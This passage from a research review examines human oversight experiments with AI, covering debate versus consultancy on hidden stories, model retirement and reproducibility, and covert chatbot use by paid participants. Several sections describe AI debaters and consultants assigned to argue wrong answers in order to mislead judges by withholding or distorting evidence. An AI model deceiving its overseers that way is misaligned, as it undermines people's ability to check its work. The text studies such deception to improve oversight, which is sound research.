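| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Quotations only | 19, who also debated | 84 | 74 (consultancy) |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | Quotations only | From the same 19 | 78 | 80 (consultancy) |
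| Khan and colleagues, human judges | Quotations only | 21 | 88 | 78 (consultancy) |
| Khan and colleagues, AI judges | Quotations only | None | 76 | 54 (consultancy) |

With no transcript, Khan and colleagues' human judges scored 60 percent, so a few of the questions must be guessable.

A better model cannot fully explain the change between the two sets of AI debates. In their first trial with human judges, Khan and colleagues used GPT-4 with the same 32,000-token context window as Michael and colleagues, without any optimization, and debate still beat consultancy. The two teams also used different prompts, judges and word limits, and Michael and colleagues had suspected that they put too little work into GPT-4's prompt. The model does matter, though, since human judges were less accurate in debate when Khan and colleagues replaced GPT-4-Turbo with two weaker debaters, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5.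 An information gap keeps the judge's ignorance constant, but the score still depends on which models debate and how the researchers instruct them.

### Why the results differ

Michael and colleagues offer three reasons why debate worked in their study but not in the one by Parrish and colleagues. Their own debates had no fixed length, so debaters always had to allow for another reply. Their judges could also ask questions, and could not skim the story themselves.

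The static debates of Khan and colleagues help to separate these explanations. They had a fixed length and no questions from a human judge, yet accuracy was the same as in the interactive version and significantly higher than in static consultancy. Debate can therefore outperform consultancy without a flexible length or questions from the judge. These debates had one more round than the longest ones of Parrish and colleagues, but this is unlikely to matter much. AI judges in the same project did best after one or two rounds, and *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports equal accuracy for one-turn and two-turn debates. That leaves the hidden story as the most likely cause, since judges can ignore the debaters only if they have the text. Michael and colleagues say both earlier experiments gave judges 90 seconds with the story, but the two-turn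 version gave them five minutes, which narrowed the gap further.

The experiments also made different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help a judge who already has the story and good quotations, while the later teams tested whether two advocates are better than one. Both answers can be right, and a side experiment by Khan and colleagues suggests that they are. AI judges who saw only the debaters' quotations were much more accurate than those who also saw the arguments, because the arguments gave the dishonest side more opportunity to mislead. This fits the 2022 finding that quotations helped and arguments did not.

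In a debate, the opponent shows the judge the passage that the other side would have preferred to leave out. Debate's lead over consultancy does not come from revealing more of the story, since human debates in Michael and colleagues' experiment revealed an average of only 3.5 percent of it, while human consultancies revealed 5.8 percent.

### A judge without the text is not a judge without understanding

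One objection is that an information gap lasts only because it leaves out the hard part of the problem. Someone who has not read a story would understand the decisive passage at once if they saw it, but an overseer of a very capable model may face a proof or a piece of software that they could not follow even with every line in view. Both teams partly accept this objection. Michael and colleagues write that their results may not extend to differences in reasoning or persuasion, and Khan and colleagues say that their strong and weak models differed only in access to information.

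Evidence suggests that the kind of gap matters. Khan and colleagues also tried debate without a hidden text, with GPT-4 debating before a weaker judge, Claude 2. On MMLU, the judge did no better with the debate than when it answered alone. With GPT-4 in every role, debate did worse than simpler prompting methods on nine of ten benchmarks. These results come from 2023 models, and Khan and colleagues recommended trying again with the next generation. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues found that, without a hidden text, judges do not consistently do better with debate than when they answer directly.

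Debates about a hidden story may also fail to trigger some of the ways debate can break down. In experiments Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described in 2020, people debated tricky physics questions, and the dishonest side could build a long argument that both debaters knew was wrong, although neither could say which step contained the mistake. Michael and colleagues did not find this to be a significant problem in their own debates, which is unsurprising when a single checked quotation can often settle the matter. A quotation helps much less when the judge cannot follow the reasoning, and some expertise, such as an intuition formed over thousands of cases, has no decisive passage to quote.

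Missing information is a real part of the oversight problem, and an experiment can isolate it. A supervisor checking a model's summary of ten thousand company emails may be able to understand any of them but not read them all, so the model could leave out the important ones. The QuALITY experiments measure this problem. The most common reason judges chose wrongly in consultancy was that they had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. This failure contributed to 52 percent of the errors in Michael and colleagues' human consultancies and 74 percent in Khan and colleagues' consultancies. The judges could understand whatever they saw, so the researchers could trace these errors to withheld evidence rather than confusion.

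This reply seems right within limits. The QuALITY results are good evidence that an opponent makes it harder to hide evidence when software can verify quotations, but weak evidence that debate helps a judge who would not understand the evidence. A protocol that failed even under an information gap would have a more serious problem, because judging is easier when the evidence is only hidden than when the judge cannot understand it.

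Carro and colleagues prefer a gap in general ability. They had Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, debate before people without expertise in the topic and before models with lower benchmark scores, and they report a gain for the human judges. This setup is closer to the situation that worries people, but it again depends on model strength, which the information gap was meant to avoid. They acknowledge that some of their AI judges were only slightly weaker than the debater, and that this may partly explain their mixed results.

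### Debaters who drift towards the same answer

Assigned answers can also go stale, because they require the model to argue seriously for an answer it has reason to think is wrong, while developers train their models to be honest. Khan and colleagues found that debaters assigned the wrong answer often conceded. This was especially common on MMLU and similar sets, where it is hard to make a persuasive case for the wrong option, and rewriting the prompts did not fix it. They recommended QuALITY partly because a long story usually contains some quotations that seem to support the wrong answer. Even on QuALITY, a small change to the consultant's prompt led to concessions on an extra 3 percent of the questions.

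Concessions make a protocol look better than it is. If the dishonest debater conceded every time, the judge would score 100 percent, and the researchers would learn nothing about a model that tried to deceive. Weak arguments for the wrong answer also distort the comparison with consultancy. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges were right 87 percent of the time when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer and 74 percent when it argued for the right one. Its bad arguments apparently gave it away. Human consultants with the wrong answer deceived the judge 40 percent of the time, so judging consultancy was much harder with people than with GPT-4.

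Carro and colleagues guard against a less obvious form of the problem, in which neither debater concedes but both end up saying much the same thing. Their debaters argue over pairs of specific statements. In one pair, the true statement is that American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market, and the false one is that it supported exploratory research. A truthful model assigned the false statement could reinterpret it by stressing that some research took place while granting that the aircraft were already flying, which would leave the judge to choose between two wordings of one position.

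To prevent this, the researchers tied each specific statement to a general stance and required debaters to reason from it throughout. The debater with the false statement about policy had to argue as if supersonic aircraft had never existed. Carro and colleagues describe convergence as a possibility without the rule, not as an effect they measured. The rule's drawback is that it fixes the dishonest debater's whole line of argument in advance, and a model free to choose its own deception might find one that is harder to refute.

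More persuasive models should help dishonest consultants fool more judges, as happened when Khan and colleagues optimized their consultants, while stronger honesty training should make them fool fewer. If a group updates its model and its consultancy score rises from 74 to 80 percent, it cannot tell from that number whether its judges have improved or its dishonest consultants are arguing less forcefully. It would need to report accuracy separately for consultants assigned right and wrong answers, and count how often consultants concede. For the same reason, Khan and colleagues advise researchers to tune debaters on how often they win when arguing both sides rather than on judge accuracy, which a debater can raise by giving up.

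## Dependence on particular AI models and interfaces

Keeping the same model for years would remove that ambiguity, but research groups rarely control the models they use. A developer may never release a model, may withdraw it, or may change it without renaming it.

### A model that was never public

The 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues depended on an assistant that only Anthropic could run. Another laboratory could have trained a similar model, since Anthropic had already published a description of its training method. But that model would have had different faults, and the participants owed much of their success to learning the faults of the original assistant.

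An outside group would also have lacked the second model, an internal one that Anthropic had trained to predict human ratings and used to pick the best of the assistant's attempts. Without both models, outsiders could not reproduce the participants' assisted scores or the assistant's best solo scores.

### Withdrawal

Most later testbeds use commercial models that run on the developer's servers until the developer shuts them down. Nobody seems to have counted how often these shutdowns affect oversight experiments, but Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) did a count for biomedicine in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*. They searched PubMed, an index of biomedical research, for papers that applied a named language model, then looked up the retirement dates of the 50 models that appeared most often.

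These models accounted for 8,931 mentions in 5,242 papers. In 42 percent of the mentions, the model had already been retired when the paper came out or was due to be retired within two years. Only 2.9 percent named a model that was already retired, so readers could usually still access the model when the paper came out. The median time from publication to retirement was 538 days, about a year and a half.

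That median covers only models with a retirement date. GPT-4o, which appeared in 1,302 of the papers, had none in July 2026, and open-weight models never get one. The count also leaves out papers whose abstracts refer only to "ChatGPT" or "Claude", because those names can't be traced to a particular model.

The time between a paper's publication and its model's shutdown may be longer or shorter in oversight research than in biomedicine. Oversight researchers often post papers online before peer review, which gives readers more time to use the model. But the newer models in the count are available for less time. Papers that used GPT-4 appeared on average 660 days before its scheduled shutdown, while those that used GPT-5 appeared only 345 days before.

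Wolfrath and colleagues compiled dates from developers' pages in July 2026, including dates for several of the models in the oversight experiments described so far.

| Experiment | Model | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | Shutdown scheduled for 23 October 2026 |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Shutdown scheduled for 23 October 2026 |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Shutdown scheduled for 23 October 2026 |
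| Khan and colleagues | Claude 2.1 | Retired 21 July 2025 |
| Khan and colleagues | Mixtral 8x7B | Open-weight, so no retirement |
| Zhou and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Shutdown scheduled for 20 October 2026 |
| Zhou and colleagues | GPT-5 | Shutdown scheduled for 11 December 2026 |

These dates apply to model families (Claude 2.1 is listed under Claude 2), and a developer may retire a particular version earlier or postpone a shutdown. If the schedule holds, after 23 October 2026 nobody outside OpenAI will be able to rerun the GPT-4 debates of 2023 and 2024 with their original debaters. The February 2026 experiment by Zhou and colleagues would lose two of its three main models before the end of that year.

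Some testbeds remain partly usable after their models become unavailable, because new judges can read saved transcripts of finished debates. In an interactive debate or a consultancy, however, the judge asks their own questions, and only a running model can answer them, so a testbed depends more on continued access to the model the more interactive it is.

An experiment can also depend on a model in less visible ways. Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo to select arguments when they optimized their debaters, and they took its choice from the probabilities it gave to the letters A and B as its next word. A group that replaces GPT-4-Turbo therefore needs a service that returns these probabilities, and the new model may select different arguments.

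Some obstacles to repeating a study are more common than model withdrawal. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, examined 85 papers from two software engineering conferences in 2024. Eighteen used OpenAI models and came with code and data that looked complete. The researchers could run only five of these studies and fully reproduced none. Incomplete materials were an obstacle in six of the 18 cases, software version conflicts in six, and retired models in five. With enough effort, researchers can sometimes repair code or install an older software library, but they cannot restore a retired model.

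### The same name, a different model

Wolfrath and colleagues treated every model still available as unchanged, which they note may understate the problem. A developer can update a model's parameters, redirect its name to another model, or change its hidden instructions without telling users.

Pan and colleagues reported that GPT-4 correctly translated 79.9 percent of a set of Python programs into other languages. In fifteen new runs by Angermeir and colleagues, the rate was roughly 46 to 55 percent. A different model version could explain the gap, but nobody can tell because Pan and colleagues did not say which version of GPT-4 they used.

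Ahmed and colleagues had tested a method for improving a model's summaries of programs by adding extra information about each program to the prompt. Angermeir and colleagues reran the test with GPT-3.5-Turbo, again without knowing which version the original study had used. The method still helped slightly with Java, but it now did worse than the ordinary prompt with Python and PHP. They suspect that a newer version of the model needed different prompting. This is the more worrying of the two cases for oversight research because the comparison between methods changed direction, whereas a drop in every score would leave the comparison between two protocols intact.

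A team might try to detect silent changes to a model by asking it the same questions every week. This works only for large changes, because a model's answers also vary from one call to the next. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions*, repeatedly asked eight models to list the rules and conditions in a set of prompts. In 72 percent of model-prompt pairs, identical requests did not all produce the same list. Sarkar concluded that he could not have distinguished a silent revision from this ordinary variation.

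A model update during a study is most likely to distort the results when a team runs its conditions one after the other. If the team tests debate in spring and consultancy in summer, the effect of an update in between could be mistaken for an effect of the protocol. Mixing the conditions week by week would protect the comparison within the study, but not comparisons with other studies. Developers also offer model versions with a date in the name, and OpenAI says it does not change these in ways that affect their outputs. Angermeir and colleagues note that it remains to be shown how far this promise holds.

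### Human studies take about as long as a model lasts

An automated evaluation can finish in days, but recruiting people, training them and watching them work takes months. Nguyen, Babe and colleagues (2024) nearly lost access to their model partway through the experiment in *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other*. The experiment was not about oversight, but like an oversight testbed, it used paid participants, a custom web page and a live commercial model. It asked 120 students who had taken one programming course to describe small programs in plain English. Codex, an OpenAI model, turned the descriptions into code, and the page tested the code.

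The pilot began in November 2022, and recruitment for the main study ran from March to July 2023. In the middle of the study, OpenAI announced that it would shut Codex down within a week. After public protest, it postponed the shutdown until early 2024, and the team finished with the same model. Without the postponement, some students would have worked with Codex and the rest with something else. The design could not easily have accommodated this change, because the researchers had balanced 48 problems so that exactly 20 students attempted each one. The new shutdown date had passed by the time they presented the results at a conference in May 2024.

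The project took 18 months from pilot to conference. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was available for 16 months, from June 2024 to October 2025. Wolfrath and colleagues counted 172 papers that used it, a third of which appeared after it had been retired. GPT-5 is also due to be available for 16 months, so a team that started its pilot on the day of release and took 18 months would publish about two months after the shutdown. Michael and colleagues needed seven months just to collect data for their debates, which is nearly half the time such a model is available.

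### Keeping a copy

Nguyen and colleagues advise against using proprietary models at all. With an open-weight model, a group can store the exact files it used and pass them on. The group can also let the non-experts retrain the model, as Cotra's original plan for sandwiching allowed.

This protection depends on the group running the model itself. Sarkar used open models, but ran them through a commercial hosting service. He took his measurements between 30 May and 11 June 2026, and on 15 July the host withdrew four of the eight models in his main results. When he checked in August, the host did not offer ten of the fifteen models named anywhere in the study. He could continue his analysis only because he had saved the raw outputs.

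Running a large model requires expensive hardware. Mistral Large 3, one of the models in Sarkar's study, has 675 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the parameters alone would require nine graphics cards with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A smaller model from the same family has 8 billion parameters and would fit on a single card, but it would be less useful for studying how people oversee a system more capable than themselves.

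The models a group can keep may also be weaker than the best ones available. When Nguyen and colleagues wrote their paper, the open model CodeLlama solved 48 percent of a standard set of Python problems, compared with 46 percent for their version of Codex and 67 percent for GPT-4. An open model could have replaced Codex, but not GPT-4, the best commercial model. For part of their analysis, they did use another open model, StarCoder, to measure how reliably each student's description worked. The standard method is to generate 200 programs from each description, which would have been very expensive with Codex for more than 2,000 descriptions.

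Whether an open model is capable enough depends on the research question. A model that can read a hidden story and argue well may be enough for debates about that story, and a sandwiching experiment on exam questions needs only a model that scores between the participants and the experts. Open models are a poorer choice for studying how people supervise a capability that only the strongest commercial models have.

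### Interfaces built around a model's faults

Software designed around one model may not suit its replacement. For example, a 2022 testbed included a reset button because the assistant tended to stand by its earlier mistakes. Participants used the button about twice per question on MMLU. On QuALITY, they used it only about once every ten questions, probably because they were short of time.

If a newer model readily admits its mistakes when questioned, the button is less useful. In 2022, participants also got better answers by asking the assistant to work through a problem step by step, much as researchers did with special prompts at the time. Newer models often do this without being asked. Of the eleven models that Sarkar tested in 2026, nine produced separate reasoning before answering. Asking such a model to show its steps probably adds much less than before, so a smaller gain from human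 help in a new run would not necessarily mean that people had become worse at oversight.

The old model's limits also determined which comparisons were possible. On MMLU, showing the model five sample questions with their answers raised its score from 57.2 to 61.9 percent. Bowman and colleagues could not try this on QuALITY, because each sample would have included a whole story, and that much text would not fit in the model's input. The model's best score on QuALITY was therefore obtained without examples. If examples would have helped there too, the participants' ten-point advantage is partly due to the model's input limit. A group with a newer model could run the missing comparison, but would then measure the human contribution against a stronger baseline than the original team did.

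Response time causes similar problems. Nguyen and colleagues decided against GPT-4, although it was better at programming, because participants who had to wait more than a few seconds might give up on a problem instead of trying again. Models that reason at length can be slower still. In one of Sarkar's tests, MiniMax M2.7 took 47 seconds to reply. Three such replies would use up nearly half of the five minutes participants had for a QuALITY question, so the time limit would restrict how much they could ask as well as how much they could read.

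Old settings can make a working model look unavailable. Sarkar first reported that models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Zhipu were inaccessible, but later withdrew the finding because his software treated any reply that took longer than 60 seconds as a failed connection. He could not prove that the time limit was the cause, because the models had since been retired.

Khan and colleagues found that some changes to their prompts worked with Claude models but not with GPT models. Replacing a testbed's model fairly therefore involves rewriting the prompts too, so the new version differs from the old one in both its model and its prompts.

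Some interface features should last longer because they do not depend on a model's temporary weakness. For example, judges will still need software that checks quotations in a debate, because a debater who has to defend a wrong answer has a reason to invent evidence however capable it is. The reset button, by contrast, was useful mainly because of how one assistant behaved.

### From single answers to software projects

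A chat window suits a question with four possible answers, but it is much less suitable when a model spends hours building software, because the user may not know what to ask for at the start and cannot review thousands of lines of code at the end. Zhou and colleagues built a different interface, in which the user makes decisions before the model begins to program.

The user starts with a short request, such as a recipe-sharing website. The system divides the project into a tree of smaller decisions under five headings, including core functions, business rules and user experience. It goes through the branches one at a time, asking the user to choose between options or rank them. The user can also answer that they don't care or don't know. After each branch, the system summarises the user's preferences and revises the rest of the tree. At the end, a model turns everything into a requirements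 document like one a professional would give to programmers.

The researchers had AI models write a requirements document for each of several real websites, which served as the user's hidden wishes. The score is the percentage of those requirements that appear in the new document. The researchers compared the tree with a free conversation and with commercial coding tools that wrote the document directly from the request. The results cover 37 cases with a simulated user.

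| Model writing the document | Coding tool, no conversation | Free conversation | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.1 | 50.3 | 67.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7 | 56.5 | 61.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4 | 35.9 | 55.4 |

The tree did best with all three models, but the size of its advantage varied greatly. The 54 percent improvement that Zhou and colleagues emphasise is over free conversation with Gemini. With Claude, the tree scored only 2.1 points higher than the coding tool. A team that had tested only Claude might have concluded that the new interface was hardly worth the effort. With Claude and Gemini, free conversation, the protocol that worked well in 2022, scored lower than no conversation at all. The coding tools also differ from a plain chat in other ways, so the conversation itself may not be the cause of the lower scores.

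The overall figures also fit poorly with the scores for the five parts of the document. With GPT-5, the tree beat free conversation by 16.7 points overall but by at most 12.8 points on any single part. No weighting of the parts could produce that result if both methods were scored on the same requirements. The tree scored higher on nearly every part, but the exact size of its advantage is doubtful.

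This testbed depends on more models than the one from 2022. DeepSeek-R1 played the user, Alibaba's Qwen model scored the documents, and the model under study wrote them. In the Gemini runs, OpenAI's o4-mini updated the tree because Gemini did not reliably follow the required data format, so the Gemini result reflects both models. Each of these models can be retired or changed independently of the others.

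One experiment offers some evidence that a component can remain useful after the models it was trained with are replaced. Zhou and colleagues trained a smaller open model to ask the questions, and rewarded it when users seldom replied that they didn't care and when the answers led to a better document. During training, Gemini wrote the documents and o4-mini updated the tree. With those two models, the extra training raised the average score from 52.7 to 55.9 percent. When the researchers replaced both with GPT-5, the trained questioner still scored higher, at 65.9 percent compared with 61.6 percent without the extra training. Its questions were evidently not tailored to Gemini's weaknesses alone, although both tests used the same simulated users.

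There is little evidence from real people. One hired non-expert worked through ten cases with GPT-5, and the documents matched the intended requirements more closely as the person answered more questions. The researchers also had Claude Opus 4.5 build websites from the documents. Sites based on the tree met 65.6 percent of the requirements, compared with 33.8 percent for sites based on a document written without interaction, but Claude Opus 4.5 also did the scoring. Zhou and colleagues left supervision of the code itself largely to future work. Their interface helps users say what they want, but users who cannot read code still need another way to check whether the finished program does it.

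## How the pool of human participants changes

A group can store a model's files and copy an interface, but every new run of the experiment needs new people. Whether someone is a "non-expert" depends on the task, so the label alone isn't enough to decide whom to recruit. The second of two experiments in Recchia and colleagues' *Confirmation bias* used questions on surgery, contract law, evidence law and the constructed language Lojban. Of the 116 participants, 16 reported professional experience in medicine and 10 in law, and three had learned a constructed language. A lawyer in this group was a non-expert on surgery and Lojban but not on contract law or evidence law.

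### Removing people who are too able

Bowman and colleagues left two people out of their 2022 results. Without help, the two had scored 84 percent on MMLU and 89 percent on QuALITY, while the others averaged 57 and 49 percent. Removing them protects the design, because someone who already outperforms the model is not overseeing a more capable system, and their high score with the model's help would mostly reflect what they already knew.

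The removal also biases the result, because the researchers selected people by one of the scores they were measuring. If the person removed from the MMLU group had scored 84 percent with the model too, including that person would have raised the group's assisted average from 75.4 to 77.1 percent but reduced the gain over working alone from 18.2 to 14.6 points. Bowman and colleagues call this a "real but unavoidable selection effect" and note that it makes it harder to observe cases where the model fails to help.

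If a later group also removes only people who beat the model, and its model scores 90 percent, the person who scored 84 percent stays in. The same rule then produces a more capable sample, so the average unaided score rises even though the public has not changed.

Bowman and colleagues could not fully rule out cheating, but from their other contact with the two participants, they judged them to be unusually good at trivia and speed-reading. That explanation was easier to believe before ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022. A team that saw the same scores today would have to consider that the participants might have used a chatbot.

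Screening people in advance avoids selecting them by their results, but it is hard to do. For their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues planned to admit only people who had taken a preliminary reasoning test and had no professional experience in medicine or law and no experience with Lojban. They recruited through Prolific, a platform for hiring research participants. So many people dropped out after the preliminary test that, following a 20-person pilot, the researchers opened the experiment to any British user with a computer and a 97 percent approval rating. Most participants were probably still non-experts, since before consulting the model they averaged 55 percent on questions where guessing would average 50 percent.

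### Experience and trust

The 2022 participants had to work out for themselves how to question a chatbot. Recchia and colleagues put those participants' methods into a tutorial, so their own participants started with this advice. The typical participant spent 18 minutes on the tutorial.

Many participants now come with habits from using AI. Some habits will help, but others may suit only older models. Someone who learned from an early chatbot to distrust its arithmetic may reject correct sums or waste time checking them. If assisted scores rise over four years while a testbed's model and questions stay fixed, the reason may be that participants have become more practised at using AI. To test this, researchers would have to compare heavy and light users of AI within one experiment. The background questionnaire for the second experiment in *Confirmation bias* covers education, language and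 professional experience, but not AI use.

People also bring beliefs about how often AI is right, and these can change a verdict even when the evidence stays the same. Suppose an assistant recommends answer A, while a participant's own research favours B by four to one. If she thinks the assistant is right 75 percent of the time, she starts with odds of three to one for A. Her research turns these into odds of three to four, so she should choose B. If she thinks it is right 95 percent of the time, the odds for A start at nineteen to one and end at nineteen to four, so she should accept A. (This assumes that her research does not share the assistant's mistakes.)

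Recchia and colleagues told participants that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". The true rate was 75 percent, but one person could read "most" as 60 percent and another as 95. Judges may also trust a model simply because someone is paying them to evaluate it, which suggests it must be good. Even if a later group repeats the sentence word for word, people who use AI every day may understand it differently from those who first read it.

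### How many participants secretly use AI

Experiments of this kind usually need to know how well people do alone, so secret use of a chatbot can spoil the comparison. Let J be the accuracy of people who really work alone, M the accuracy of the chatbot, and q the share of answers that people copy from it. The measured unaided accuracy is then

(1 − q)J + qM

If participants score 57 percent without copying (J) and a chatbot scores 95 percent (M), copying 8 percent of their answers from the chatbot raises the measured score to about 60 percent. Keeping an old model in the testbed so that runs stay comparable does not prevent this, because participants can still copy from a current chatbot in another window.

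The most direct measurement comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026). It surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers and matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users to their Prolific records. The records covered 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026, or about 1,750 per person, so these were experienced study participants. According to the title, AI-assisted submissions are rare and highly concentrated, but researchers routinely approve them. ChatGPT histories don't show help from other chatbots, so the method may miss some cases.

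Requiring a high approval rating doesn't screen out participants who use AI if researchers approve their work. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) required a rating above 98 percent on both Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk for a five-minute survey about drones and privacy, which they ran in July and August 2025. They flagged 8 percent of participants on Prolific and 83.7 percent on Mechanical Turk as likely users of AI. The Prolific figure is only four people out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 19 percent, but the difference between the platforms is far too large to be chance.

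Parrish and colleagues recruited the judges for their single-turn debates on Mechanical Turk. A group that repeated the study there today with the same questions and pay might collect answers from chatbots, or from people who hardly read the story. In Xu and Malkin's survey, two fifths of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related IP addresses, which may mean some of them were working together.

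Higher estimates of AI use on Prolific often measure something other than the share of responses written with AI. Stanford's business school reports that nearly a third of about 800 Prolific users said they had used AI in some of their survey work, but that could include someone who used it once in hundreds of surveys. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports that 45 percent of participants in one Prolific study copied or pasted text. That is at best an upper bound on AI use, since people copy and paste for many reasons. Xu and Malkin found copying or pasting in 30.7 percent of their responses and considered none of it suspicious.

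A team cannot simply correct its scores with the formula above, because people who use AI for part of a study may not use it for the rest. The leading chatbots could all answer Xu and Malkin's multiple-choice comprehension question, yet only 67.4 percent of the suspected AI users got it right, compared with 90.9 percent of the other participants. Xu and Malkin suspect that some of the AI users pasted AI text into the open questions and clicked through the rest without reading. In an oversight experiment, such people could lower the unaided score rather than raise it.

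### How well detection works

Researchers often rely on weak clues to detect AI use. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from online workers. Of those, 44 had noticed AI-written answers, and the signs they mentioned most were an AI-like style and unusually fast completion. But in Xu and Malkin's data, the suspected AI users were if anything slower, with a median time of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else.

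Xu and Malkin got further by recording what people did on the page. They flagged anyone who copied survey text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, anyone who pasted at least once for every open question, and anyone who admitted using AI. Nobody on Prolific admitted it. The researchers had no independent way to know who had used AI, so they could not say how many people these rules missed or wrongly flagged.

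Prolific sells a similar check. Prolific's *Authenticity checks* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of 0.6 percent and a precision of 98.7 percent, so nearly everyone it flagged in the company's tests had used AI. Precision falls when AI use is rare. If 20 of 1,000 participants use AI and the check catches all of them, it will also flag about six of the 980 honest participants, so nearly a quarter of the people it flags will be honest.

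AI agents that operate a web browser can complete a whole survey without a person. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* puts them at no more than 1 percent of respondents on most platforms. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a test in which Prolific's check caught all 125 surveys completed by agents and flagged none of the 124 completed by humans. The lead author works for Prolific, and the test covered only five agents. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) reaches a less optimistic conclusion, based on a survey given to 3,242 people in late 2025 and to nine agents in early 2026.

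Some commercial agents currently help researchers by refusing to complete surveys that ask participants not to use AI. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin told three agents to complete a version of the survey that included this request. Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude refused every time, and Perplexity's agent finished 7 of 30 attempts. A developer could change this behaviour in any update, so it is not a reliable safeguard for a testbed.

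Checks based on copying and pasting also work poorly in oversight experiments. Recchia and colleagues encouraged participants to paste parts of the question into the chat box, so a rule that treats pasting as suspicious would flag people who followed the instructions. In the unaided condition, participants often only choose between options, and the page can't detect someone reading the question to a chatbot on a phone.

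### Bans, recordings and a puzzle

Xu and Malkin also tried to prevent AI use. When they asked Prolific participants not to use AI, the share they flagged fell from 8 percent to zero, but each group had only 50 people, so the difference could be chance. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced suspected AI use, but it was still at least 27.5 percent, and 29.4 percent of the responses were now useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question.

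For their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired freelancers through Upwork, told them not to use systems "such as ChatGPT, Bard, Bing Chat", and had them record their screens during about 20 minutes of web research per question. The main comparison had 106 people with 48 questions each, which could produce up to 1,700 hours of video, far more than a small team can watch. The recordings also wouldn't show someone using a second device. The ban has become harder to follow because search engines now place AI-written summaries above their results. A group that copied the old instructions would have to decide whether reading these summaries breaks the rule.

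In the first experiment, Recchia and colleagues had used another check, a logic puzzle that they designed to be too hard for GPT-4. They based it on the video game *The Adventures of Lolo*. The player has to collect five stars on a grid and carry them to a chest, pushing blocks into place to hide from two medusas whose gaze kills. Participants received a jumbled list of moves and had to pick out the useful ones and put them in an order that works.

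A correct answer to the puzzle was evidence that a participant was human only while no available model could solve it. Models have improved so much since GPT-4 that a later group would have to test the puzzle on current ones first, and might have to replace it every year. A wrong answer proved nothing, since participants could submit a guess after ten minutes. The puzzle also came after the main task, so someone could have asked a chatbot about contract law during the task and then solved the puzzle without help. The stated conditions for keeping a participant's data did not include solving the puzzle.

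A check in the opposite direction should last longer. Researchers could include a few questions that almost no layperson can answer but any recent chatbot can, and flag participants who get them all right. Better models would only make this check more sensitive. It would sometimes flag an honest person with rare knowledge, so researchers should examine a flagged participant's answers more closely rather than exclude them automatically.

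### When people refuse to work without AI

Participants who dislike working without AI may also stay away or avoid part of the work. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gives the clearest account of a human experiment that ran into this problem (METR, 2026). The experiment studied productivity rather than oversight. Experienced open-source programmers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided for each one whether they could use AI. In the first study, with data from February to June 2025, tasks took 19 percent longer with AI.

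METR began a second study in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first, and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI (confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more), and the new ones an estimated 4 percent less (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). In February 2026, METR called these data an unreliable signal and said the true speedup was probably larger.

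More developers than before declined to take part in METR's study because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who joined, 30 to 50 percent said they were withholding some tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided tasks that would take him twenty hours but that AI could finish in two. Some developers were also less likely to finish a task when METR did not allow AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

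Random assignment cannot correct this, because it makes only the submitted tasks comparable. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI would cut seven of them to nine hours and three to one hour, saving 34 percent of the total time. If the developer withholds the three tasks that AI speeds up most, the measured saving is 10 percent.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Based on interviews and surveys, it attributes the change in the participant pool mainly to developers' higher expectations of AI, but accepts that the lower pay probably contributed. Nobody can separate the two effects, because pay and expectations both changed between the studies. Paying a random half of the new developers the old rate would have helped to separate them.

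Oversight researchers normally assign the questions, so their participants cannot withhold the ones that AI would make easy. The lesson does apply to the condition without AI, because the people who rely on AI most may turn down the study, leave partway through, or secretly use AI anyway. If everyone works both with and without the model, as in 2022, those who decline or leave will be missing from the assisted condition too, and the sample will lean towards people who use AI little or distrust it.

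METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, so that developers give up AI for less time. Shorter experiments should also suit oversight research, though not all of it, since the 48 questions in the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues took about 16 hours of research. METR could also give every developer fixed tasks, as most oversight experiments already do, or assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. Under the second design, developers would have less incentive to withhold particular tasks, but METR expects it to worsen the selection of developers and detect effects less reliably. Its remaining ideas are questionnaires, records of how developers use AI in their ordinary work, and tests of AI agents working on their own.

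### What to record about participants

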